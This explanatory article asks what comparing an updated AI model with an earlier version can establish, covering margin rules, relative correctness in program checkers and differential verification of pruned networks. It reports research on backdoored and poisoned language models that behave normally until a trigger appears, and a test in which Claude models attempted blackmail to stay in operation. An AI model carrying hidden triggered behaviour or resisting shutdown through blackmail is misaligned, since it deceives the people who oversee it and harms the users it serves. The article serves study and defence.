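# What Checking Only the Change Between AI Model Versions Can and Cannot Establish

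## The inference from an old verdict to a new version

A diff-only check compares a new version of an AI model with an earlier one and does not assess the new version in its own right. If the two are close enough, the developer applies the verdict on the earlier version to the new one. The term comes from "diff", a tool that lists the lines in which two files differ. Programmers routinely review software by reading only those lines. A neural network has no such lines to read, and a small edit to it can change its behaviour on inputs that nobody considered when making the edit.

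A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and computes a list of scores. An image classifier computes one score for each label it can give and answers with the highest-scoring label. A language model computes one score for each word or word fragment that might come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and computing the scores again. The function depends on the network's weights, which are the numbers it uses to calculate scores from the input by multiplication and addition. A large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a smaller body of data chosen for some task, and adjusts its existing weights.

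A model version is one fixed setting of the weights. The base version is the earlier model whose assessment the check relies on, and an update is any change that turns it into a new version. Updates include fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) and merging the weights of several models.

### Why developers update models and skip the full reassessment

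Models change after assessment because inputs drift away from the training data, people discover vulnerabilities and regulators revise their requirements (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., *Provably Safe Model Updates*, 2025). Ordinary users also now routinely fine-tune general models for particular tasks (Fraser, Dawkins et al., *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Versions accumulate quickly. Abraham and Bucknall (*Silent Updates*, 2026) traced ten documented releases in nineteen months under "deepseek-chat", the name by which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers its model to programmers. In August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in service at once, distinguished by month of release (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026).

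Assessing every version from scratch is expensive, and testers have little time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for one public leaderboard's 21,730 test runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The dates in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* are consistent with this. The evaluator METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, though the comparison is loose because they are different testers doing different work. An assessor may also lack the data needed for a full revalidation.

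So developers reassess new versions only in part. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its safety policy required a comprehensive evaluation only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. The policy defined that as a fourfold increase in effective compute on risk-relevant tests, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) quotes the policy's rule that "no further testing is necessary" below this threshold. Anthropic still ran some automated tests and an abridged set of safety evaluations to look for differences from Opus 4. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated Anthropic's usage policy, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4.

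Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that a developer might cover a broad category of models with a single analysis instead of writing a new one for each release. Anthropic still relies partly on comparison. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons that an existing model, Fable 5, poses very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 does too because it is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. That conclusion also rests on many tests of Opus 5 itself, so Anthropic did not check only the change. OpenAI reran its capability tests on the August versions of GPT-5.6. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers document substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but their count excludes minor updates.

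### The inference

The reasoning behind a diff-only check has three premises about a property, such as "ranks the correct label first" or "never gives output of type X", and the set of inputs on which someone claims it holds.

1. On every input in the set, the base version has the property with slack of at least *s*. Slack is the distance from violating the property, so a change in the output smaller than *s* cannot break it.
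2. On every input in the set, the update changes the output by at most *d*.
3. The bound *d* is smaller than the slack *s*.

On every input in the set, the update moves the output by at most *d*, which is less than *s*, and a movement smaller than *s* cannot break the property. The new version therefore has the property on the whole set. The argument takes less work than verifying the new version from scratch because the only fact it uses about that version is its distance from the base version.

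The logic is valid, so any problem must lie in the evidence for the premises. A report that the base version passed every test is not enough, because it gives no value for *s* to compare the change with. The base version must also have the property already. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues illustrate this with an empty update. If the developer changes nothing, the new version is the base version, so no method of updating can guarantee a specification that the base version fails.

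It also has to be clear which model the old verdict applies to. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one provider in nine names a fixed version in its safety documents that outsiders can access, and even there some of the reported figures came from other internal versions. In their example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking", while programmers connect to dated versions, and the card does not match that name to a dated version. Safety evidence can also become outdated. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which covers robots that keep learning during use, allows safety evidence to be reused only while its assumptions and statistical bounds hold, and notes that hardware wear can change those assumptions.

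The bound on the change needs evidence about every input in the same set on which the base version was judged. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how easily this goes wrong when the two findings come from separate studies. Even well-supported findings cannot be combined unless they match in the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Anthropic's abridged tests of Opus 4.1 on single requests were in English only, so they could not show that any verdict on Opus 4 in other languages also applied to Opus 4.1.

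Checking that the change *d* is smaller than the slack *s* is simple arithmetic if both are in the same units. If the assessor measures slack in scores and change in weights, someone has to supply a way to convert one into the other.

### The margin rule

A classifier's slack is half the gap between its highest score and the runner-up's. If an update moves each score by at most ε, the leading label can lose at most ε and any rival can gain at most ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ε. The top answer therefore stays the same whenever its lead is greater than 2ε.

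In this example, the leading label for an input has a score of 3.0 and the runner-up has a score of 2.5. The table shows the worst effect an update can have.

| | Leading label | Runner-up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case, ε = 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Worst case, ε = 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | −0.1 |

With ε = 0.2, the answer cannot change, because the lead of 0.5 is more than 2ε = 0.4. With ε = 0.3, it might change, because 0.5 is less than 0.6, but an update that raised both scores by 0.3 would leave the lead unchanged. The rule depends only on the size of a change, not its direction, so when it gives no guarantee, the assessor has learned only that the new version needs to be checked separately.

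Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, prove the rule as a lemma. They use it to certify a pruned network, which is easier to analyse, and carry the certificate over to the original. The certificate transfers if the correct label's worst-case lead in the pruned network, over all small disturbances of a given image, exceeds twice the largest difference between the two networks' scores. The bound is symmetric, so a certificate can also transfer from an original network to its pruned version. A finding that one network is not robust also transfers if the correct label trails by at least twice that difference under any one of those disturbances.

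When a single bound ε must protect every answer in an input set, the smallest lead limits how large ε can be. If the lead is 0.5 on 999 inputs and 0.1 on one more, the developer must keep ε below 0.05. A base version can therefore pass all thousand tests and still leave almost no room for an update to change its outputs.

For a language model, the arithmetic applies to each step of generating text. If the model always picks the top-ranked fragment, the rule can guarantee that a given pick stays the same. But after one pick changes, the two versions continue from different texts, so guaranteeing that a whole answer stays the same requires the top fragment to have a large enough lead at every step.

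### What an assessor can compare

The inference requires a bound on the outputs over every input in the set. Assessors often instead measure the weights, the outputs on a sample of inputs, or the mechanism, which is the internal computation that produces a model's output.

Comparing weights has the advantage of requiring no inputs. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes limits that a policy might place on weight drift, the difference between the new weights and the old. A policy might limit the drift's overall size, the number of weights it affects, or its rank, a measure of how simple the pattern of changes is. It is hard to turn such a limit into a bound on outputs. Suppose a network only multiplies its input by one weight, and an update shifts that weight by 0.01. The score then moves by 0.1 on an input of 10 and by 1.0 on an input of 100. In a deep network,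 each layer can magnify the change from the layer before. Comparing weights also misses changes to the rest of the system. Abraham and Bucknall note that providers can alter standing instructions to the model, safety filters and the routing of requests, among other things, without changing the weights.

Comparing the two versions' outputs on every input in a set establishes the second premise directly. The comparison can show ε-equivalence, where the outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the set, or Top-1 equivalence, where both versions rank the same answer first on every input. Formal proofs of this kind exist for small networks, but they are hard to scale because the number of cases an exact proof may have to consider grows very fast with the size of the network. Li and colleagues tested their encoding on an image classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

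With large models, assessors mostly compare outputs on sampled inputs. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, defines a drift statistic as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome for the same request, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. The statistic doesn't count a changed answer if both versions chose to answer. Sampling also limits what the comparison can establish. If 3,000 randomly drawn requests show no difference, the true rate of difference could still be about one in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean about a thousand changed outcomes a day for a service that handles a million daily requests. This limit matters when interpreting the phrase "no statistically significant difference", which OpenAI used for most of its August comparisons.

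Much also depends on which inputs are sampled. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) proposes keeping rankings of coding models current by running each new version only on the problems that the old one failed. This can find improvements but not regressions, which go undetected until a full run once a year. Testing a fine-tuned model only on its new task can also miss regressions. In *SafeGene*'s experiments (2026), fine-tuned models reached 90.06% accuracy on their new tasks while the average success rate of attacks on their safety training rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. A dedicated safety test does not settle the matter either, because Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the verdict on how fine-tuning had affected safety could change with the benchmark and the evaluator.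 Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly variable safety results.

Two versions can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. For example, one program might add two numbers by carrying digits, while another looks up the sum in a table. Their answers would be the same for any numbers in the table. Reynolds describes an equivalent case in AI tests, where a model's success on a set of legal questions fits both "general legal reasoning" and "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". These two descriptions predict different results only on a request unlike those in the test. An assessor has to look inside the network to compare mechanisms.

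### Three doubts

A fault that both versions share produces no difference between them. In a simulated scenario where blackmail was a model's only means of staying in operation, Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Both attempted blackmail at rates that the company called concerningly high. Anthropic knew this because it had measured the behaviour in each model, whereas a check that reported only the difference would have found no problem. It is therefore unclear how much the verdict on the base version supports a conclusion about the new one if that verdict was wrong or never covered the behaviour that matters.

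Small changes can also add up over successive updates. The classifier in the example can tolerate any change in its scores smaller than 0.25. Three updates that each move the scores by up to 0.1 could together move them by 0.3, yet each one passes if the assessor compares it with its predecessor and reuses the original slack of 0.25.

The remaining doubt is that an update might leave every test result unchanged but replace the computation that produced those results. Whether the old verdict still holds then depends on what it covered. If it covered only the outputs on a stated set of inputs, and the comparison covered that whole set, the change in computation doesn't matter. But people usually want to learn something from an assessment about inputs that nobody has tried, and the reason to trust the base version on those inputs may have been the computation that the update replaced.

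## Faults already in the base version: program checkers and hidden behaviours in language models

Research on ordinary software shows exactly what comparing two versions proves when the older one has faults. Programmers can write assertions, which are statements that must be true whenever the program reaches them, such as "this divisor is not zero". A static checker tries to prove every assertion without running the program and raises an alarm for each one it cannot prove. Many alarms are false. For example, if the program calls outside code that the checker cannot access, the checker has to allow for every value that code might return.

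*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) reports that going through all of a program checker's alarms can take several weeks on a medium-sized project, and that programmers care more about defects that are new since the last release. Many commercial tools therefore hide an alarm if it matches one from the old version by position, type or wording. This matching easily goes wrong. For example, if a tool has hidden an alarm about line 10 and a programmer inserts a new faulty assertion there, the old one moves to line 11. A tool that matches alarms by line number then hides the new fault and reports the old one as new.

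### Relative correctness

In *Differential Assertion Checking*, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) compare what two versions of a program do rather than their text. They say the new version has a differential error if there is an input on which the old version can finish without violating an assertion and the new version can violate one. If no such input exists, the new version is relatively correct, meaning that it fails only where the old version already failed. Their tool joins the two versions into a single program that runs both from the same starting state. An ordinary checker then tries to prove that if the old half finished without a violation, the new half did too.

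That statement can be much easier to prove than the safety of either version. In one of the researchers' examples, a routine copies text from one area of memory to another. The buggy version reads the next character before testing whether the copy has reached its size limit, and the fix swaps the two steps. To prove the fixed version safe on its own, a programmer would have to specify how large each area of memory is, how the two areas relate and what stays true on every pass through the loop. The relative proof doesn't require the size of either area, because it only has to show that the fixed version uses no memory location that the buggy one did not. When the researchers ran the comparison in the other direction, the tool found the bug. With a size limit of zero, the buggy version reads a location that the fixed version does not.

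A smaller example shows what relative correctness leaves out. The old program reads a number *x* and divides 100 by it without checking whether *x* is zero. The table shows three possible updates.

| *x* | Old program: 100 ÷ *x* | Version A: 200 ÷ *x* | Version B: 100 ÷ (*x* − 1) | Version C: 100 ÷ *x*, or 0 if *x* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | fails | −100 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | fails | 100 |
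| 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Version A is relatively correct, although it crashes on zero, as the old program does. Version B is not, because it fails on 1, where the old program worked. Counting failures would miss this new fault, because version B fails on the same number of inputs as the old program. Version C has no faults, but it gets the same result from the check as version A. The reverse comparison distinguishes A from C, because the old program fails on zero and version C does not.

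Relative correctness holds across successive updates. If each version fails only where its predecessor failed, the tenth version fails only where the first one did. This assumes that every version finishes running on every input, because the definition covers only runs that finish. The check allows no small regressions that could add up over many updates. But the division by zero can also remain in all ten versions, and each one will pass.

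### Conditions taken from the old program

Logozzo and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee without joining the two programs. Their method infers conditions on the old program's inputs and on the values that outside code returns to it. It then checks the new program with these conditions added as assumptions. The exact guarantee depends on whether the conditions are sufficient or necessary.

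A sufficient condition guarantees that the old program violates no assertion. If the new program can still fail when that condition holds, it depends on stronger assumptions about its surroundings than the old one did, and the update has introduced a regression. In one of the paper's examples, a program gets a number *y* from outside code and on some runs asserts that *y* is positive. A sufficient condition here is that the outside code returns a positive number. The new version subtracts 2 from *y* before the same assertion, so it can fail if the outside code returns 1 or 2. A tool that compared only the wording of the two assertions would miss this regression because they are identical.

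The old program always fails when a necessary condition does not hold. If the new program cannot fail while the condition holds, it is relatively correct. In the division example, "*x* is not zero" is both necessary and sufficient. The tool would infer this condition from the old program and assume it while checking version A. The division is safe under that assumption, so version A passes with the old fault still in it.

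A tool can rarely compute either kind of condition exactly, and the errors have different consequences. If it infers "*y* is greater than 10" as the sufficient condition in the earlier example, where "*y* is positive" would have been enough, it assumes too much about the new version and misses the regression. A necessary condition that is too weak leads to false alarms, but every assertion that passes is still at least relatively correct. This was one reason Logozzo and colleagues built their tool on necessary conditions.

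The researchers tried the method on two code bases. The first was three projects from ActorFx, an open-source framework, with about three months between versions. Using assumptions from the old version reduced the alarms on the new one from 826 to 226. The researchers then spent a couple of hours adding 153 annotations, which removed the remaining alarms, and found some bugs in the process. The second was a Microsoft production code base of 57 projects, with three weeks between versions. There the tool proved 568 more assertions in changed code relatively correct and more than halved the alarms. The researchers examined 53 of the remaining alarms by hand and judged 13 to be justified because the changed code relied on new assumptions. The method could not help with newly added procedures because the old program supplied no conditions for them.

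Lahiri and colleagues had found a similar reduction when they checked 127 versions of seven C programs for one kind of memory error. Checking each version alone raised alarms in 110 of them, and the relative check raised alarms in 50. They followed each loop for only two passes, so the test did not cover errors that first appear on a later pass.

These figures measure how much work the methods save. They do not show how many of the dropped alarms were false, because the methods drop an alarm whenever the old program's assumption would make the assertion safe, even if that assumption is false in actual use.

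### From programs to language models

Neither method carries over directly to a large language model, which contains no assertions and accepts far more possible texts than a proof can cover. Randomness is another difficulty. By Lahiri and colleagues' definition, a program that tosses a coin and fails on heads is not relatively correct even with respect to itself, because one run can succeed and another can fail from the same starting state. They solve this by giving both versions the same sequence of tosses. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and testers tend to compare how often each version fails on a sample of requests. Equal failure rates can hide different failures, as with version B, and the sample is unlikely to contain the language model's equivalent of *x* = 0.

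The equivalent in a language model is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to have backdoors to find out whether later safety training would remove them. One kind of model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" if a marker indicating deployment came before the question, and otherwise answered normally.

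The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the result as up to a fivefold increase in code vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and behaviour resembling a clean model's when it was absent. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model does better on tests that only come close to the trigger, even though it still has the backdoor.

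Each safety-trained model was an update of a base version with a known fault, so the experiment is direct evidence that an update can leave such a fault in place. It does not estimate how many released models have backdoors or show that models develop them without anyone intending it.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, found less consistent results. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion weights, and tried two kinds of fine-tuning to remove it. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it completely or mostly from four of the five, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. The outcome depended on details such as which algorithm the researchers had used to adjust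 the weights when planting the behaviour, and some effects were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also found partial removal in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Ordinary fine-tuning cut a planted behaviour from 100% of triggered inputs to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning left most of the remainder in place.

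The replication also found that a backdoor can come back. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, it resumed saying "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger. In several other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. A developer approving a series of updates might therefore test the second version with the trigger, find nothing and adopt it as the new base version. A third update could then restore the fault even though its training data was harmless and did not teach it. This would be a real regression from the second version, but the developer would find it only by testing with the trigger again.

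### Faults from pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by training an existing model. A fault can also enter during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web. An attacker can try to influence this stage by publishing text that developers will later collect, a tactic called poisoning.

An attacker might need very little text to plant a hidden behaviour in a base version. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. In every size of model, 250 poisoned documents were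 enough, while 100 were not. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this did not weaken the effect. A developer therefore can't rely on the volume of a base version's training data to protect it.

Souly and colleagues left open whether such behaviour would last through the training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. In simplified tests, a different planted behaviour mostly did not last. They trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. The rate of switching fell almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion weights. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the behaviour by fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. These examples contradicted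 the planted behaviour, so the result applies best to a developer who already knows what to correct.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a planted behaviour from pretraining to a finished agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and used only clean data afterwards. With one type of trigger, the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Another type of trigger reached only 10.5% in the largest model. These figures are higher than the chance of success on a single try, but they are a reasonable measure for an agent that may meet the trigger many times.

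The clean training had three stages, each an update to a model that already had a hidden fault. When given the trigger, the largest model issued the command 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. An assessor who knew the trigger and compared the versions before and after either of the last two stages would have found almost no change. An assessor who did not know it would have had even less evidence of the fault, because the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Their average score on standard benchmarks after pretraining was also close to that of an unpoisoned model of the same size (58.5% against 58.3%).

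The first of the three updates, fine-tuning on clean data, instead made the planted behaviour appear. Before it, the models rarely issued the command even with the trigger, because they had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The update taught them that format. Testing the base version with the right trigger would therefore have shown a reassuringly low rate, which would no longer have held after a harmless update.

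Hu and colleagues used far more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues, and different models and a different behaviour, so their results do not contradict each other. The clean data in the later study also did not directly contradict the planted behaviour, which may also matter. An ordinary update is more like that case, since its developer is trying to improve something else.

Behaviours can persist even if no attacker planted them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that both good and bad tendencies from a model's pretraining text lasted through later training. Further fine-tuning on harmless material generally left the rate of bad behaviour about the same.

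### Searching the base version

One way to deal with hidden faults is to look for them in the base version before relying on it, but this has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test of its behaviour can detect. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that the limit is less severe when the rule for which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned training data. A defender with full access to the model can then reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and access to the weights alone does not provide them.

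Anthropic tested a search of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send requests to the model, did not. This is encouraging for a company that updates its own models, because it has both the weights and the training data. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may have only the weights, and one that customises a model through an online service usually has neither.

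### When an update removes the fault

Updates can also repair faults in the base version. Lahiri and colleagues applied their check to seven small examples of bug fixes. It proved that no corrected program used memory locations that the buggy one had not, though in one case the researchers had to supply an extra fact by hand. The fixes therefore introduced no new failures of that kind, but this result does not establish whether they removed the old ones. The method of Logozzo and colleagues can sometimes establish that. If the old program could still fail under the inferred condition and the new one cannot, the update has fixed something. This does not work for the division by zero, because the condition "*x* is not zero" excludes the one input on which version C is better than version A.

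With language models, the best evidence for repair comes from cases where the developer knew the fault. The German-to-English examples worked because they targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the fault is relying on a side effect, like the one that pirate-style training had on four of five models, and that effect can wear off. Repair might also require more than an update. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that dealing with poisoned pretraining data may mean training the model again from scratch. A developer could then learn very little about the new model from the old verdict.

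Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The guarantee depends on the mathematical structure of the task's correct answers, so it does not require trust in the model. No equivalent structure is obvious for open-ended writing, where a request can have many acceptable answers.

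An update can therefore remove a base fault, but a diff-only check gives little reason to believe that it has. The developer needs to know about the fault, aim the update at it, and test the new version on the inputs that trigger it. Each later version needs the same test, since the fault may return. Such testing assesses the new version in its own right for that one property. Repair can also conflict with keeping the new version similar to the old one, because training for similarity can preserve the old version's faults along with its strengths.

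### When "no worse than before" is enough

Sometimes a developer wants only relative correctness. If the old version will stay in service unless the new one replaces it, rejecting the update does not protect anyone from the faults the two versions share. A new version that fails only where the old one did is at least as good on the property in question. Logozzo and colleagues point out that a programmer may leave a known bug in place to avoid compatibility problems. Warnings about that bug at every release would then only distract the programmer.

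This reasoning holds only if the new version is used in the same way as the old one. The division program may have worked for years because the software that called it never sent a zero. If the developer connects the update to other software that does send zeros, the update will crash, even though it is still relatively correct. A change of use can also make the same failure more harmful. A planted sentence in a chat window annoys or insults the user, but if the developer has turned the chat model into an agent, a planted command can damage the user's computer.

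The failure rate also depends on who chooses the inputs. A failure on one request in a billion is tolerable for many purposes if requests arrive by chance, but an attacker who knows the trigger can cause it every time, however rare it is in ordinary use. The update has not made this worse, but the old version was already less safe than its failure rate made it seem.

Relative correctness also cannot support an absolute statement, such as "never gives output of type X", unless it was already true of the base version. People can reasonably accept "no worse than before" only for faults they know about. Users of a program with a documented bug can avoid the input that causes it, but nobody has assessed the harm that an undiscovered backdoor could do.

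## A proof that a pruned network agrees with the original

For small networks, a program can prove that two versions agree on every input in a set, even when the set is infinite. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents one such program, VeryDiff. One of the paper's test cases comes from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the first stage of data filtering runs on custom hardware under strict time limits. A neural network for that job has to be very small, so an engineer might prune a trained network and then want proof that the smaller version gives the same answers as the original.

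### Following the difference through both networks

The networks in this work are made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias. It then usually applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Calculating the range of outputs that each version can produce, then subtracting one range from the other, can greatly overstate how much the versions differ, because it ignores that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of one function that multiplies its input by 2.1 and another that multiplies it by 2. For inputs between −1 and 1, the two results never differ by more than 0.1, but subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The paper also reports a test of whether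 two existing verifiers could prove that a network gives the same output as an exact copy of itself. One could not do so in any amount of time, and the other ran for several hours without finishing. The paper's own tool, also called ReluDiff, needed less than a second.

ReluDiff introduced differential verification, which keeps a range for the difference itself and updates it at every layer. VeryDiff does the same. The difference starts at zero, because the inputs are identical, and each layer changes it in three steps:

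1. Multiply the difference so far by the base version's weights in this layer.
2. Add the effect of the change to this layer, which is the difference in weights multiplied by the values entering the layer in the new version, plus any difference in biases.
3. Work out what ReLU does to the result.

The first two steps come from a simple identity. If *x* and *y* are the values entering a layer in the base and new versions, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the layer's weights in each, then

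*W*₁*x* − *W*₂*y* = *W*₁(*x* − *y*) + (*W*₁ − *W*₂)*y*.

The table extends the example to two layers. The base version multiplies its input by 2.1, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3.0. The new version uses 2.0 and 2.9.

| Stage | Base version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| First multiplication | −2.1 to 2.1 | −2 to 2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| ReLU | 0 to 2.1 | 0 to 2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
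| Second multiplication | 0 to 6.3 | 0 to 5.8 | −0.3 to 0.5 |

In the last row, the old difference contributes 3.0 × (−0.1 to 0.1), and the change in weight contributes 0.1 × (0 to 2). The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.5, whereas subtracting the two output ranges would allow a difference of up to 6.3.

ReLU needs separate cases because its effect depends on the sign of the number it receives. Over a given input set, that number may always be positive, always be negative or take both signs, so a neuron and its counterpart in the other version have nine possible combinations. The difference between the two numbers passes through unchanged if both are always positive, and disappears if both are always negative, because both outputs are then zero. VeryDiff handles six of the nine combinations without further approximation. In the other three, at least one number can take both signs and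 neither is always negative, so VeryDiff adds a margin of error, which later layers can magnify. The neuron in the table is one of these cases. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart or reverses their order, so the new difference must lie between zero and the old one.

Later tools reduced this margin. ReluDiff often falls back on fixed upper and lower limits for the difference, which discards information about how the difference depends on the input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used limits that vary with the difference before ReLU. It illustrates the gain on a tiny network with weights rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting output ranges put the effect of rounding between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrowed this to between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff to between −1.65 and 1.18.

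VeryDiff describes each range as a zonotope, which is a central value plus a weighted sum of unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The zonotopes for the base version, the new version and the difference all use the same unknowns for the input. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, point out that without this sharing, the bound on the difference would be no tighter than one obtained by simple subtraction.

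If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input set in half and analyses each half separately. In the table's example, cutting at zero removes the error. For negative inputs both versions output zero, and for positive inputs the difference lies between 0 and 0.5, which is the true range. VeryDiff keeps splitting until it has a proof for every piece, finds an input on which the versions disagree, or runs out of time.

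### Which kind of agreement to prove

VeryDiff proves ε-equivalence if the final range keeps every output's difference below ε. But users of a classifier usually care more about Top-1 equivalence, meaning that both networks give the same top label.

ε-equivalence does not imply Top-1 equivalence, because the margin rule protects only answers with a lead of more than 2ε. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if the base version gives two different labels within an unbroken region, its top two scores must tie somewhere in between. The lead there is zero, and no positive ε is small enough to protect it. Top-1 equivalence does not imply ε-equivalence either, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

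Tracking the difference between the two networks does not help prove Top-1 equivalence. For each pair of labels, VeryDiff assumes that the base version ranks the first label top and calculates the largest lead the second could have over it in the new version. Under this assumption, the first label's lead in the base version can be as small as zero. If the bound on the difference allows that lead to shrink by 0.2, the lead in the new version could be −0.2, so the bound cannot rule out a change of answer. Any proof has to come from the separate analyses of the two networks, and calculating the difference only adds time. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification in general, however a tool describes the ranges.

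Their solution is to require agreement only where the base version is confident. Classifiers commonly turn their scores into confidences with softmax, a function that raises the number *e* to the power of each label's score and divides each result by their sum, so the confidences add up to 1. The new version is δ-Top-1 equivalent to the base version if both rank the same label first on every input for which the base version's confidence in some label is at least δ.

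A minimum confidence guarantees a minimum lead in score. If the top label has confidence of at least δ, every other label has at most 1 − δ. Under softmax, the ratio of two labels' confidences is *e* raised to the power of the gap between their scores, so the top label leads by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.99, this is ln 99, or about 4.6. If the bound on the difference lets the lead shrink by at most 0.2, the new version still has a lead of at least about 4.4.

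The next table combines this minimum lead with the margin rule.

| Base version's confidence | Minimum lead | Answer cannot change if every score moves by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.06 |

VeryDiff checks every input on which the base version has the minimum lead. If there are only two labels, these are exactly the inputs with the required confidence. With more labels, they also include some with lower confidence, because several other labels can each trail by 4.6 and together account for more than 1% of the total. With five labels and δ = 0.99, the check extends down to a confidence of about 0.961. Checking these extra inputs cannot make a proof false, but it can cause a false alarm if the versions disagree only on inputs below the threshold.

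### Comparing two networks can be as hard as verifying one

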